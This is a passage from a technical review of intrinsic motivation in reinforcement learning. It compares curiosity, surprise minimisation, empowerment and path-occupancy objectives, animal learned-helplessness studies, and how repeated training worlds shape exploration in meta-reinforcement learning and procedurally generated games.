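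For learning progress, the closest evidence comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. LPM's intrinsic reward gradually fell as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered an unseen region after about 20 million steps. The agent soon began to score, whereas RND needed at least 40 million steps to reach similar scores. An agent whose reward has faded can evidently still respond to something new. The experiment doesn't show what led the agent to the new region while its reward was low.

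### What decides behaviour then

If no action has a higher expected return than another, policy-gradient updates have no consistent direction. A curious agent with nothing left to learn therefore keeps the policy that its earlier training produced, apart from gradual drift caused by sampling error. Unlike an untrained agent, it may keep sweeping through every room or returning to the last place where it was learning. This follows from the update rule, but none of these experiments isolated the effect.

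Exploration habits learned in one environment can be useful in another. Parisi and colleagues trained agents on intrinsic reward alone, then froze the resulting policy and used it to guide exploration in new environments while a second policy learned the task.

An entropy bonus discourages the agent from repeating its habits. When all other rewards are equal, the bonus is the only part of the objective that differs between policies, and it is largest when the agent chooses every action equally often. The agent therefore moves aimlessly instead of staying still. The size of the bonus determines when this happens. For example, an agent using LPM's logarithmic reward might face a single choice between the corner and the screen after 100 visits to each. The best policy would choose the corner 58% of the time with the entropy weight that Hou and colleagues used in the maze (0.03), but almost always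 with the weight they used in Atari games (0.001).

Reward normalization can make tiny differences matter again. *BYOL-Explore* divides each intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose an agent visits two places equally often and receives 0.02 at one and 0.04 at the other. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the normalized rewards are 2 and 4. If both rewards later shrink a hundredfold, the standard deviation shrinks with them and the normalized rewards are still 2 and 4. *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses ensemble disagreement to train driving agents, also subtracts the running mean:

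r_norm = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

The two places then give normalized rewards of about −1 and +1, until σ becomes as small as the constant ε. An agent with normalized rewards is indifferent only if its rewards are truly equal. Otherwise it may pursue whatever small errors remain, including noise the method failed to remove.

*BYOL-Explore* can also clip all below-average rewards to zero so that the agent concentrates on the largest errors. Combined with learning progress, this clipping could make the agent attracted to noise again. Suppose the corner always gives a normalized reward of 0, while a noisy screen gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. If the running mean is 0, clipping raises the screen's average to 0.5 and leaves the corner's at 0. This is a prediction from the formulas, and Hou and colleagues list no such step among their settings.

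The evidence on normalization is mixed. Jarrett and colleagues used both steps with their hindsight reward, which became very small but never reached zero, and did not see agents get trapped by the remaining noise. *BYOL-Explore* took its normalization from RND, yet the RND agent in the small maze still stopped exploring, so normalization evidently does not always keep an agent going once it has nothing left to learn.

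Once intrinsic reward is equal everywhere, even a small extrinsic reward determines which policy is best. An agent that has already found a goal can then concentrate on reaching it. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that reducing the weight of the intrinsic reward during training improved results in almost all of its simulated scenarios.

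If the only extrinsic reward is a penalty for moving, the agent should become passive. Suppose each visit to the corner carries a penalty of 0.01 and standing still carries none. The fall in raw error is smaller than this penalty from the eleventh visit onwards, and LPM's logarithmic reward is smaller from about the hundredth. In this example, standing still becomes the best choice even though the agent could still learn a little more.

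### Running out too early, and starting again

An agent can also become indifferent while part of its environment is still unknown. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* describes intrinsic rewards as reactive because they become associated with things the agent has already observed. A learning-progress agent that has mastered one room may have no experience suggesting that opening a door would bring more progress. Ensemble disagreement has an advantage here because the agent can calculate it for an action before trying it.

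Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used that property to train a robot arm directly on the disagreement between its models. The arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its test steps, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error by ordinary reinforcement learning. The two trained arms differed in both reward and training method, so disagreement alone may not explain the gap between them.

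Another remedy is to clear part of the agent's memory at the start of each episode, so that familiar places count as new again. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the Never Give Up agent does this. Parisi and colleagues show that this can fail when there is no extrinsic reward. Suppose an agent starts at A and can go either to D, a dead end, or to B, where it can move to C and back. If its visit counts reset every episode, the route through B and C always offers more novelty than staying at D, so the best policy never visits D.

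They instead reset the counts at random moments, with a probability of at most 1 − γ per step, or no more than once every 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99. The agent then often begins an episode with its visits to B and C still counted, which gives it a reason to try D.

Resets keep the agent moving even when it has nothing left to learn. In a fixed environment, it would revisit the same places indefinitely, earning novelty rewards only because it has lost its records. These repeat visits are useful if the environment can change, because an agent whose rewards have permanently faded has no incentive to check for changes.

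## Agents rewarded for predictability or for control

A curiosity reward runs out once the agent has learned all it can, leaving it with no preference about what to do next. Two other kinds of intrinsic reward do not run out, but either can produce an agent that hardly moves. Surprise minimisation rewards the agent for seeing what it expected, and empowerment rewards it for being able to affect what happens next.

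### The dark-room problem

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep surprise low. Surprise here means −log p(s | m), the improbability of a sensation s under the organism's model m of the world, and free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Predictive processing is a related family of theories in which the brain's main aim is to minimise its prediction errors.

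Critics object that an animal could best avoid surprises by finding a dark, silent room and never leaving, yet real animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates this objection as a conversation between its three authors. Friston answers that a dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, whereas an organism minimises H(s | m), its average surprise given what its model leads it to expect.

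Suppose an agent can see either darkness or one of eight equally common outdoor scenes. Its model gives darkness a probability of 1% and each scene about 12.4%, so each look at darkness brings 6.6 bits of surprise and each look at a scene brings 3.0. An agent that minimizes surprise under this model should leave a dark room, even though the sensations there have an entropy of 0 bits, compared with 3 bits outdoors.

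This works only as long as the model doesn't change. Suppose the model learns by counting, and its starting expectations count as much as 100 past observations. After 12 observations of darkness, it assigns darkness a higher probability than any single outdoor scene, and from then on the agent should stay in the dark. Friston's answer therefore requires expectations that don't easily change with new evidence. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same defence and allows for both innate expectations, such as not being dehydrated, and learned ones.

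Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that such expectations would get an agent out of the room, but doubt that they explain why it leaves. They compare the explanation to a reply by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that children talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Sun and Firestone argue that "we predict that we won't linger in dark rooms" has the same weakness, because either people make no such prediction or the theory can invent a matching one for anything they do.

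A person lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier, so appealing to hunger doesn't defend the theory. It is also hard to find a prediction that evidence can never change. People on a religious fast or a hunger strike seem to revise even "I drink when I'm thirsty".

Defenders of the theory have given two replies. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, propose that some predictions about the body have high innate precision, meaning the brain gives them a lot of weight. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent minimising its errors over the long term will explore now to predict better later.

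In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily expectation, and note that people would still want to leave. They also object that nobody has specified how long the "long term" is over which people are supposed to reduce prediction error. A terminally ill patient who takes a long-awaited trip has little future error left to reduce.

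A mathematical result supports their first point. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that minimises expected free energy, the long-term quantity that Seth and colleagues have in mind. They prove that, in a deterministic world with an unlimited, discounted future, this agent behaves like one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Any policy that keeps it alive for ever is then equally good, including lying still in a room while a drip feeds it. However, the agent already knows how its world works, so it has nothing to be curious about.

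The appeal to built-in expectations therefore assumes activity rather than explaining it, unless evidence other than the behaviour shows what the agent expects. Friston comes close to conceding this when he calls the argument a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection, and points to cave-dwelling animals as real dark-room agents. Natural selection could explain why most animals expect variety, but then selection, rather than the minimising of surprise, explains why they move.

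Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match, all minimising surprise, to show how much their behaviour depends on the model each one uses. One robot's model predicts images made of blobs, and it does nothing, while another's predicts fine texture, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag.

If animals learned these expectations from their surroundings, those raised in bare housing should find bareness unsurprising and explore less. But in the pig experiment by Luo and colleagues, pigs that started life in barren pens explored slightly more than the others. This counts against a simple version of the idea, though its defenders could still argue that pigs' expectation of straw is innate.

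### Surprise minimisers in unstable and static worlds

An artificial agent makes a better test, because the researcher writes down what it expects. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent with the reward

r_t = log p_θ(s_t)

where p_θ is a simple probability model of the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. A familiar state earns more than an unfamiliar one. The policy also receives the model's parameters as input, so it can learn to accept surprises now in return for a more predictable situation later.

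Berseth and colleagues tested agents rewarded for predictability in worlds that become disordered if left alone. In *Tetris*, where falling blocks pile up unless the player completes rows, the agent learned to play almost perfectly with no task reward. In a version of *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks in *Tetris* and threw the humanoid off the cliff.

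These worlds already contain about as much variety as an agent could create. In *Tetris*, the novelty-seeking agent raised the entropy of the states it visited by only 1.5 relative to random play, while the surprise-minimising agent lowered it by 11.9. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the novelty seeker raised entropy by 17.2 and the surprise minimiser lowered it by 2.9. Where random play is predictable, an agent has little surprise to remove, and Berseth and colleagues expect their surprise-minimising agent to find trivial solutions.

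Under the reward formula, an agent that has settled on one square of an unchanging grid earns more by staying there than by doing anything else. For example, the agent's model of a ten-by-ten grid might start with a count of one for each of the 100 squares. After 50 steps on the same square, staying there earns log(51/150) = −1.1, while moving to a new square earns log(1/150) = −5.0. The gap widens with every step the agent stays.

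Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed this in two small worlds. One contained butterflies that flew about at random until the agent caught them, and the other was a static maze with a goal. The surprise-minimising agent caught butterflies, which made its world calmer, but stood still in the maze. A surprise-maximising agent reached the goal in the maze but left the butterflies flying. The same objective can therefore make an agent active or passive, depending on whether its world changes by itself.

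An agent rewarded for minimising surprise may seek out a dark room even in an unstable world. Berseth and colleagues built a haunted house in which enemies chased the agent but could not enter one of the rooms. The trained agent searched for the doors, whose positions changed every episode, and accepted more surprise early on to reach the safe room. It learned to do this only with an added bonus for rarely visited states, because the surprise-minimising reward alone didn't make it explore enough to discover the room.

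Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that chooses before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It favours whichever choice moves the entropy of its states, H, further from that of a random agent, H_rand:

f = |H − H_rand| / H_rand

In the maze, this agent learned to find the goal consistently. The measure reflects control, since a random agent can't steer its surroundings towards order or disorder. In a room where actions change nothing, f would be 0 for both choices, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

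### Empowerment

Empowerment measures control directly. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions A could carry about what it will sense next, S′:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first entropy is high when many different things could happen next, and the second is high when the outcome stays uncertain even after the agent has chosen its action. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three distinguishable outcomes and empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a room where actions have no effect, empowerment is 0.

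A screen of static that the agent cannot influence is also worth 0, because its randomness adds equally to both entropies and cancels out. The television with a remote control, which trapped curious agents, is much less attractive to an agent that seeks empowerment. If pressing the button always changes the picture, the button adds one distinguishable outcome to the four moves, raising empowerment from 2 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, however many channels there are.

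How much control an agent measures can depend on how far ahead it looks. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a world where the agent presses 0 or 1 twice and then sees whether the two presses differed. Neither press alone gives any information about the next observation, so one-step empowerment is 0. Together they determine what the agent sees, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. An agent looking only one step ahead would therefore miss the control it has.

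Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment gives an agent an incentive even when it has nothing new to learn. But empowerment measures what the agent could do, so an agent loses no empowerment by never using its options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested agents that always move to the most empowered state within reach. In a grid of four rooms, these agents settled in the middle of a room, where they could reach the most squares. They left only when they needed food, and then went back. If it didn't need food, such an agent would walk to the centre of a room and stay there.

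Belikov considers a reward that the agent earns only by acting:

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here q is the probability that an inverse model assigns to the agent's action, given its result. If the agent always does the same thing, both terms are 0 and it gets no reward. It gets the most reward by taking actions that are hard to predict but easy to identify from their results, so it has to keep moving.

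For an agent rewarded for control, a switch with 16 settings that it can select directly is worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits per step, twice as much as open floor. Belikov argues that an agent might flip such a switch endlessly, and compares this to people becoming hooked on computer games. This habit differs from passivity, and also from degenerate novelty-seeking, because the agent knows exactly what each setting does. Unlike curiosity, the reward won't fade as the switch becomes familiar.

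Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can fix this, and proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and low energy would make the agent's movements weaker and less reliable. The agent would then have less control wherever it was, which would give it a reason to find food. He plans to test this in a world of predators and prey with a controllable toy, measuring how long agents spend on the toy with and without the energy limit. He has not yet reported any results.

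The formula suggests that the limit would mostly interrupt the habit rather than break it. Suppose a tired agent's actions fail half the time, each failure producing one of the other outcomes at random. The switch's value then falls from 4 bits to 1.05 and the open floor's from 2 bits to 0.21, so the switch is still the best toy in the room. After a meal, its value returns to 4 bits. The agents that shuttled between the middle of a room and the food also had an energy limit, which added a trip to their routine but didn't make them explore. Belikov's other suggestion, a world with rivals that compete for the toy or disturb it, may work better, although he notes that agents could divide the toys among themselves.

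### Keeping many paths open

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a different objective, which rewards variety in behaviour for its own sake over the whole future:

V(s) = E[Σ_t γ^t (α·H(A | s_t) + β·H(S′ | s_t, a_t))]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. With β = 0, this resembles the entropy bonus that keeps agents' actions random, except that here it is the entire objective. In open space without limits, the best policy is a random walk.

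Behaviour becomes more purposeful when the agent can die, because a dead agent has no more choices to make. In the four-room grid, each room had a little food in a corner, and every step used energy. The path-occupancy agent headed almost straight for food when its energy was low and roamed through all four rooms when it was high. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, even though the researchers added enough randomness to its actions to match the two agents' survival. An agent that moved only at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

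When β is above 0, noise becomes attractive again. In one noisy room, any action moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, but those that gave more weight to the future spent less, because they couldn't reliably get from there to food.

The table compares the three objectives in four simple environments. It shows the highest average reward per step, in bits, that an agent can get once it knows the environment. For path occupancy, α = 1 and β = 0.

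| Place | Surprise minimisation | Empowerment | Path occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor with four working moves | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unchanging room, four actions with no effect | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Four pictures in random order, four actions with no effect | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Switch with 16 settings | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only the empowerment objective penalises a loss of control. The path-occupancy agent gets as much reward for pressing four dead buttons at random as for walking about, so in a room it couldn't affect, it would stay busy and achieve nothing. This is true only if the designer counts the dead buttons as separate actions. If the designer lists them as a single action, the reward drops to 0. The surprise minimiser scores well in any room that stays still, whether or not it could have changed anything there.

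### What lack of control does to animals

Salge and colleagues cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness as one motivation for empowerment. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that the dogs could end by pressing a panel. A yoked group received matching shocks but could not end them, and a third group received none. A day later, all the dogs received shocks that they could escape by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the yoked dogs failed to escape, while the other dogs generally learned to.

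The two shocked groups received matching shocks, so the difference between them must come from control. Comparison with the untreated dogs shows that the yoked dogs became worse at escaping and did not merely miss a benefit. In Schulz's similar experiment with language models, the main effect was a missed benefit.

Seligman and Maier originally concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they reversed this explanation, arguing that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events and that what an animal learns is that it has control. Both accounts predict that only the yoked dogs will fail, so we can't tell which is right from the behaviour of the three groups.

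The evidence for the revision comes from studies of rat brains. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which leads to passivity. If the rat can end the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. When researchers silenced that region during escapable shock, the rats still learned to end the shocks, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had had no control.

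In *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (2009), Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan treat control as an animal's prior belief about how much outcomes in a new situation will depend on its actions. A much simpler model shows how such a belief can produce passivity. Suppose an animal thinks there is a 50% chance that escape is impossible and a 50% chance that each attempt has a 20% chance of working. An attempt takes 1 unit of effort, and escape is worth 50 units. The first attempt has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 5, well above the effort required. After ten failures, the animal thinks there is only about a 10% chance that escape is possible. The expected value of another attempt is then just under 1, so the animal stops trying.

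If it takes that belief into a new box where escape is easy, it won't try there either, so it never finds out that it was wrong. An agent that has learned from penalties to stand still is stuck for a similar reason. In this model, the revised account of helplessness roughly corresponds to an animal that starts with little belief in control and needs some successes before it will act.

The shock experiments don't show that a dull room makes an animal passive. The yoked animals had plenty of stimulation, in the form of intense, painful shocks, but no control over it. A bare pen may offer little to see and little to control, but the two don't always go together. An empty grid is dull but fully controllable, while a television with no remote can be interesting but not controllable. If Maier and Seligman's revision is right, dullness alone shouldn't trigger this kind of passivity, because it involves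 no prolonged aversive event. A bare pen could still leave an animal without the experience of control that would protect it later.

Separating the effects of control from those of stimulation requires a yoked experiment with harmless events. Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux (1986) raised infant rhesus monkeys in groups that received the same food and treats, but only some groups could get them by their own actions. The monkeys with control were later less afraid of a frightening toy and explored an unfamiliar playroom more. A shortage of stimulation cannot explain the difference, because the yoked groups received just as many treats.

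## When repetition in training teaches exploration and when it suppresses it

Like the monkeys that Mineka and colleagues raised, artificial agents can carry exploration from training into a new place. Whether they do depends partly on how their training worlds repeat. An agent may train in the same world in every episode, or in a world that stays fixed for several episodes before a new one replaces it. These two kinds of repetition have opposite effects on exploration.

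Suppose an agent must open one of two boxes in each episode. The left box always holds a reward of 0.5. The right box holds a reward of 1 in 30% of worlds and nothing in the rest, and its contents never change within a world.

If there is only one world, the agent needs to open the right box just once during training. Its network can then store the answer, and the trained agent goes to the better box without checking. In a new world it would go to the same box. If the world changes after every episode, checking is never worthwhile, because the right box gives an average reward of 0.3 and what the agent learns is useless by the next episode.

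Checking does increase total reward when each world lasts 30 episodes. Opening the right-hand box in the first episode lowers expected reward by 0.2, but in 30% of worlds the agent then gets an extra 0.5 in each of the other 29 episodes, for an average net gain of 0.15 × 29 − 0.2 = 4.15. Even three episodes are enough for a net gain. The agent needs a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, because whether the right-hand box is better varies between worlds and its weights can't store that.

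### Exploration without an exploration bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether this arrangement is enough to make an agent explore when its only objective is reward. They used a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains across many worlds so that it can adapt to a new one using its memory, without changing its weights. They expected exploration to require repeating worlds, a memory, and training that credits an action with rewards from later episodes.

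The agent was a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimated value. After each episode, a new world replaced the current one with probability 1/n, so a world lasted n episodes on average.

One task was a three-armed bandit, with three options that each pay out with a fixed but unknown probability. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes and a goal, where reaching the goal in t steps earned 1/t. The table scales reward so that random play scores 0 and an agent that already knows the environment scores 1. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's value, draws a random value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

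| Mean episodes per world | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

Shortening the memory also lowered reward, most steeply in Frozen Lake, where each episode takes up more of the memory. The worlds here lasted 30 episodes on average.

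| Memory in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The bandit agent did slightly better with 256 tokens of memory than with 1024, though the confidence intervals overlap. More memory evidently stops helping once it can hold the information the agent needs.

The third condition mattered less. When training ignored all rewards from later episodes, the bandit agent did about as well as before, while the Frozen Lake score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's value estimates vary haphazardly with the details of a long record, which would have much the same effect as the random guesses in Thompson sampling, but they acknowledge that they have no theory to establish this.

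### How much of this was exploration

Rentschler and Roberts judged exploration mainly by reward, reasoning that agents that explore find better strategies. For the bandit, the bottom row of the first table therefore can't show whether the agent tends to explore. When a world lasts for one pull and the arms start out indistinguishable, every strategy earns the same as random play on average, so the score has to be about 0 either way.

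The rows above it have a milder version of this problem. Thompson sampling explores by design at every block length, yet its score fell from 0.614 to 0.092 as worlds became shorter, because it had less time to use what it found. The trained agent's falling score therefore doesn't show that it stopped exploring. A better test would train agents on short-lived worlds and then count how many arms they try in long-lived ones.

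The study has two more direct measures of exploration. In the bandit, the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more predictable with experience. This is the expected pattern if the agent explored first and then exploited what it had learned, although random choices would also vary. In Frozen Lake, the researchers plotted where the agent spent its time over ten trials on one map. They describe the agent exploring widely at first, then focusing on paths to the goal.

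The percentages on the map don't fit that description well. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the one below it, compared with 73% from the eighth episode onwards. The share of steps ending in a hole fell from about 9% to 0.2%. This looks more like an agent that learns where the holes are and gradually gets further from the start. In some trials it never found the goal, and it wasted many steps walking into walls.

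The training data also weakens the claim that exploration came from reward alone. All of it came from actions chosen uniformly at random, so the agent learned from thorough exploration it did not have to do itself. Random actions work in a three-armed bandit or a small grid, but in the 20-step task described earlier, where they succeed once in a million attempts, they would find almost no rewards to learn from. The researchers also filled the agent's memory with random play before each test. They don't say whether any of it came from the test world. If it did, the agent started with information it had not gathered.

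The experiments support the narrower claim that an agent trained on varied experience can learn to use its memory of a repeated world without a bonus for novelty.

### When finding out costs something first

Even with repeated worlds and a memory, an agent may not learn to explore if it has to give up reward to do so. Norman and Clune (2023) explain why in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. An untrained agent can't yet make good use of what it discovers, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then teaches it not to explore, and without exploring it never learns to use discoveries.

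In the two-box example, an untrained agent that keeps choosing at random after opening the right box earns an average of 0.4 per episode, less than the 0.5 it would get from always opening the left one. Over 30 episodes, an agent that checks the right box earns more than one that always opens the left only if it then picks the better box more than about 71% of the time.

Norman and Clune built a bandit of this kind, with one arm that always gave a reward of 0.5 and others whose rewards averaged 0 but were sometimes much higher. In four of five training runs, RL², a standard meta-reinforcement learning method, learned to pull only the safe arm, which earned it exactly 50 points in 100 pulls. Thompson sampling averaged 123.3 points. When the safe arm gave 0 instead of 0.5, RL² explored and did well.

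In a second task, agents moved through a dark grid with hidden rewards drawn evenly from between −4 and 2. A newly found reward is worth −1 on average. Only a third of the rewards are positive, and those average 1, so an agent that returns only to positive rewards gains an average of a third of a point per discovery in each later episode. It needs more than three later episodes to gain more than it first lost. RL² and a related method, VariBAD, rarely moved in this task, but they moved consistently when the rewards ranged from 0 to 2.

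The third task was a maze where the agent could see three reward sites but not whether each was worth +1 or −1. The agents had memory and their worlds repeated, but they still became passive under both methods. In all five runs, they learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0.

Norman and Clune address this by training two policies. One maximises reward in the current episode. The other earns credit only when the episode after its own goes better than any before, so penalties in its own episode don't count against it. After training, a search finds how many episodes to spend exploring before switching to the first policy. This method scored 127.7 in the bandit and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would average at most 0.64. They warn that an exploring policy that ignores penalties could be dangerous outside a simulation.

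Rentschler and Roberts's tasks had no safe option of this kind, since all three arms looked alike and falling into a hole carried no penalty. Their training method may also be less prone to the trap. Deep Q-learning values an action as though the agent will follow it with the actions it currently rates highest, so the agent's early mistakes count less against exploring.

### Novelty over a lifetime and within an episode

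Repetition also determines which novelty bonus works. The lifetime and per-episode bonuses that Henaff and colleagues compared in the lava rooms described at the start have these formulas:

b_life(s) = 1/√N(ψ(s))

b_ep(s) = 1 if N_e(ψ(s)) = 1, and 0 otherwise

ψ(s) is whatever feature of the state the designer chooses to count, such as the agent's position. N counts how often it has occurred in all of training, and N_e how often in the current episode.

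When every episode uses the same world, the lifetime bonus acts as a record of where the agent has already searched. Suppose an agent has time to walk down only one of ten corridors per episode, and one corridor ends in a reward. Under the per-episode bonus, all ten corridors count as new in each episode, so the agent has no reason to switch and has a one in ten chance of having settled on the right one. Under the lifetime bonus, the agent receives 0.1 per square in a corridor it has walked 100 times and 1 per square in one it has never entered, so it moves on to other corridors until it finds the reward.

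The same record of visits is misleading when the agent's world keeps changing. If the agent has visited the top-left corner of earlier maps 10,000 times, the bonus for visiting that corner is now 0.01, even on a map where it contains the goal. This is why the lifetime bonus failed in the lava rooms, where its score fell to 0.59 with three maps and 0.02 with ten. The per-episode bonus rewards the agent for covering the whole map in each episode, which is harder, but an agent that manages it will find the goal wherever it is.

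The result depends on what is counted as well as on the number of maps. The environments come from MiniHack, a family of dungeon games that also show text messages. In the lava rooms, counting those messages instead of positions reversed the result. The table gives average rewards over five runs.

| Environment | Feature counted | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
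| Corridors, one map | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Lava rooms, new map every episode | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Lava rooms, new map every episode | Message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Locked room and key, new map every episode | Message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Henaff and colleagues conclude that a lifetime bonus works when the counted feature is about as valuable in one episode as in the next. For example, a message that a door has opened is a good sign on any map, but a position that is good on one map is useless on the next. The same set of worlds can therefore be varied or repetitive, depending on which features are used to describe it.

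Multiplying the lifetime and per-episode bonuses worked well in all four cases but was not always best. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor spaces, agents given the product explored better than those given lifetime bonuses but worse than those given a per-episode one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, which never changes, the product nearly matched the lifetime bonus. Adding the bonuses brought no clear benefit across 16 MiniHack tasks, probably because the lifetime bonus shrinks during training until the per-episode bonus dominates the sum. These results are scores, except in Habitat, where there was no task reward, and they come from agents still earning a bonus, so they don't show what an agent would do in a new world after training.

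### How many worlds an agent needs

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) found that training on randomly generated levels lets agents cope with new ones in some games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how many levels this takes. They built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

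In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and an agent that failed went back to the first. Agents became competent at the early levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Both experiments measured only the final score, so they show that repetition suppresses transferable skill, which may include exploration.

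Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, separated the two. They trained some Procgen agents on the game's reward and others on an intrinsic reward for spreading out their visits:

r_int = log ‖s_t − s_near‖

Here s_near is one of the most similar states from earlier in the same episode, so the agent earns more reward for views unlike those it has already seen. The researchers then tested both kinds of agent on new levels. The table shows how much worse agents trained on 200 levels performed on the new levels than on the training levels.

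| Game | Agents trained to explore | Agents trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| *Jumper* | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| *Miner* | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Exploration transferred much better than reward-seeking did. Zisselman and colleagues argue that an agent can memorise the specific route that reward teaches it, but exploring is too varied to memorise. The reason may be simpler in *Maze*, where following the wall is a good way to explore almost any layout. Unusually, the exploring agents also avoided the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and cut off their reward. The smallest training set had 200 levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether exploration learned in a single level would transfer.

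The researchers applied the finding by training several reward-seeking agents and one explorer. In a new maze, the system follows the reward-seekers when they agree and explores when they don't. It solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method.

Memory can even make memorisation easier. In another test, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, so that an agent had to bump into things to find out where it was. After training on 128 such mazes, an agent with memory solved 85% of them but did about as well as random play in new mazes. Exploration can thus serve only to identify which training maze the agent is in.

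Parisi and colleagues did compare training in one environment with training in several. Their own reward favours rare states and rare changes to the surroundings:

r_int = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) counts visits to the new state, and N(c) counts how often the same change c has happened. Rarer changes earn more reward, so opening a door earns more than taking a step. The agents were trained on this intrinsic reward alone, in either one MiniGrid environment or three. They were then placed in new environments, without further training, and measured by how many distinct ways they affected objects.

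Agents with this reward explored every test environment, and training in three environments made them the best starting point for learning new tasks. Agents trained on prediction error, random network distillation or the RIDE bonus behaved almost randomly, and did worse after training in three environments than in one. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of MiniGrid, which the agents' models learned to predict before the policies had learned to explore. In realistic apartments, agents with these older rewards often covered less of a new home than a randomly moving agent. More varied training therefore helps only if the objective still lets the agent learn from the variety.

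Variety within one kind of task may not help with another. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that adapted to new versions of a simulated walking task after training in 10,000 environments. The same method failed to generalise to five new robot-arm manipulation tasks after training on 45 others. Like the earlier results, these are task scores.

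*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, the agent with the largest training set. AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, with between one and six attempts at each. Extra attempts improved its score on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved over repeated attempts about as fast as human players did.

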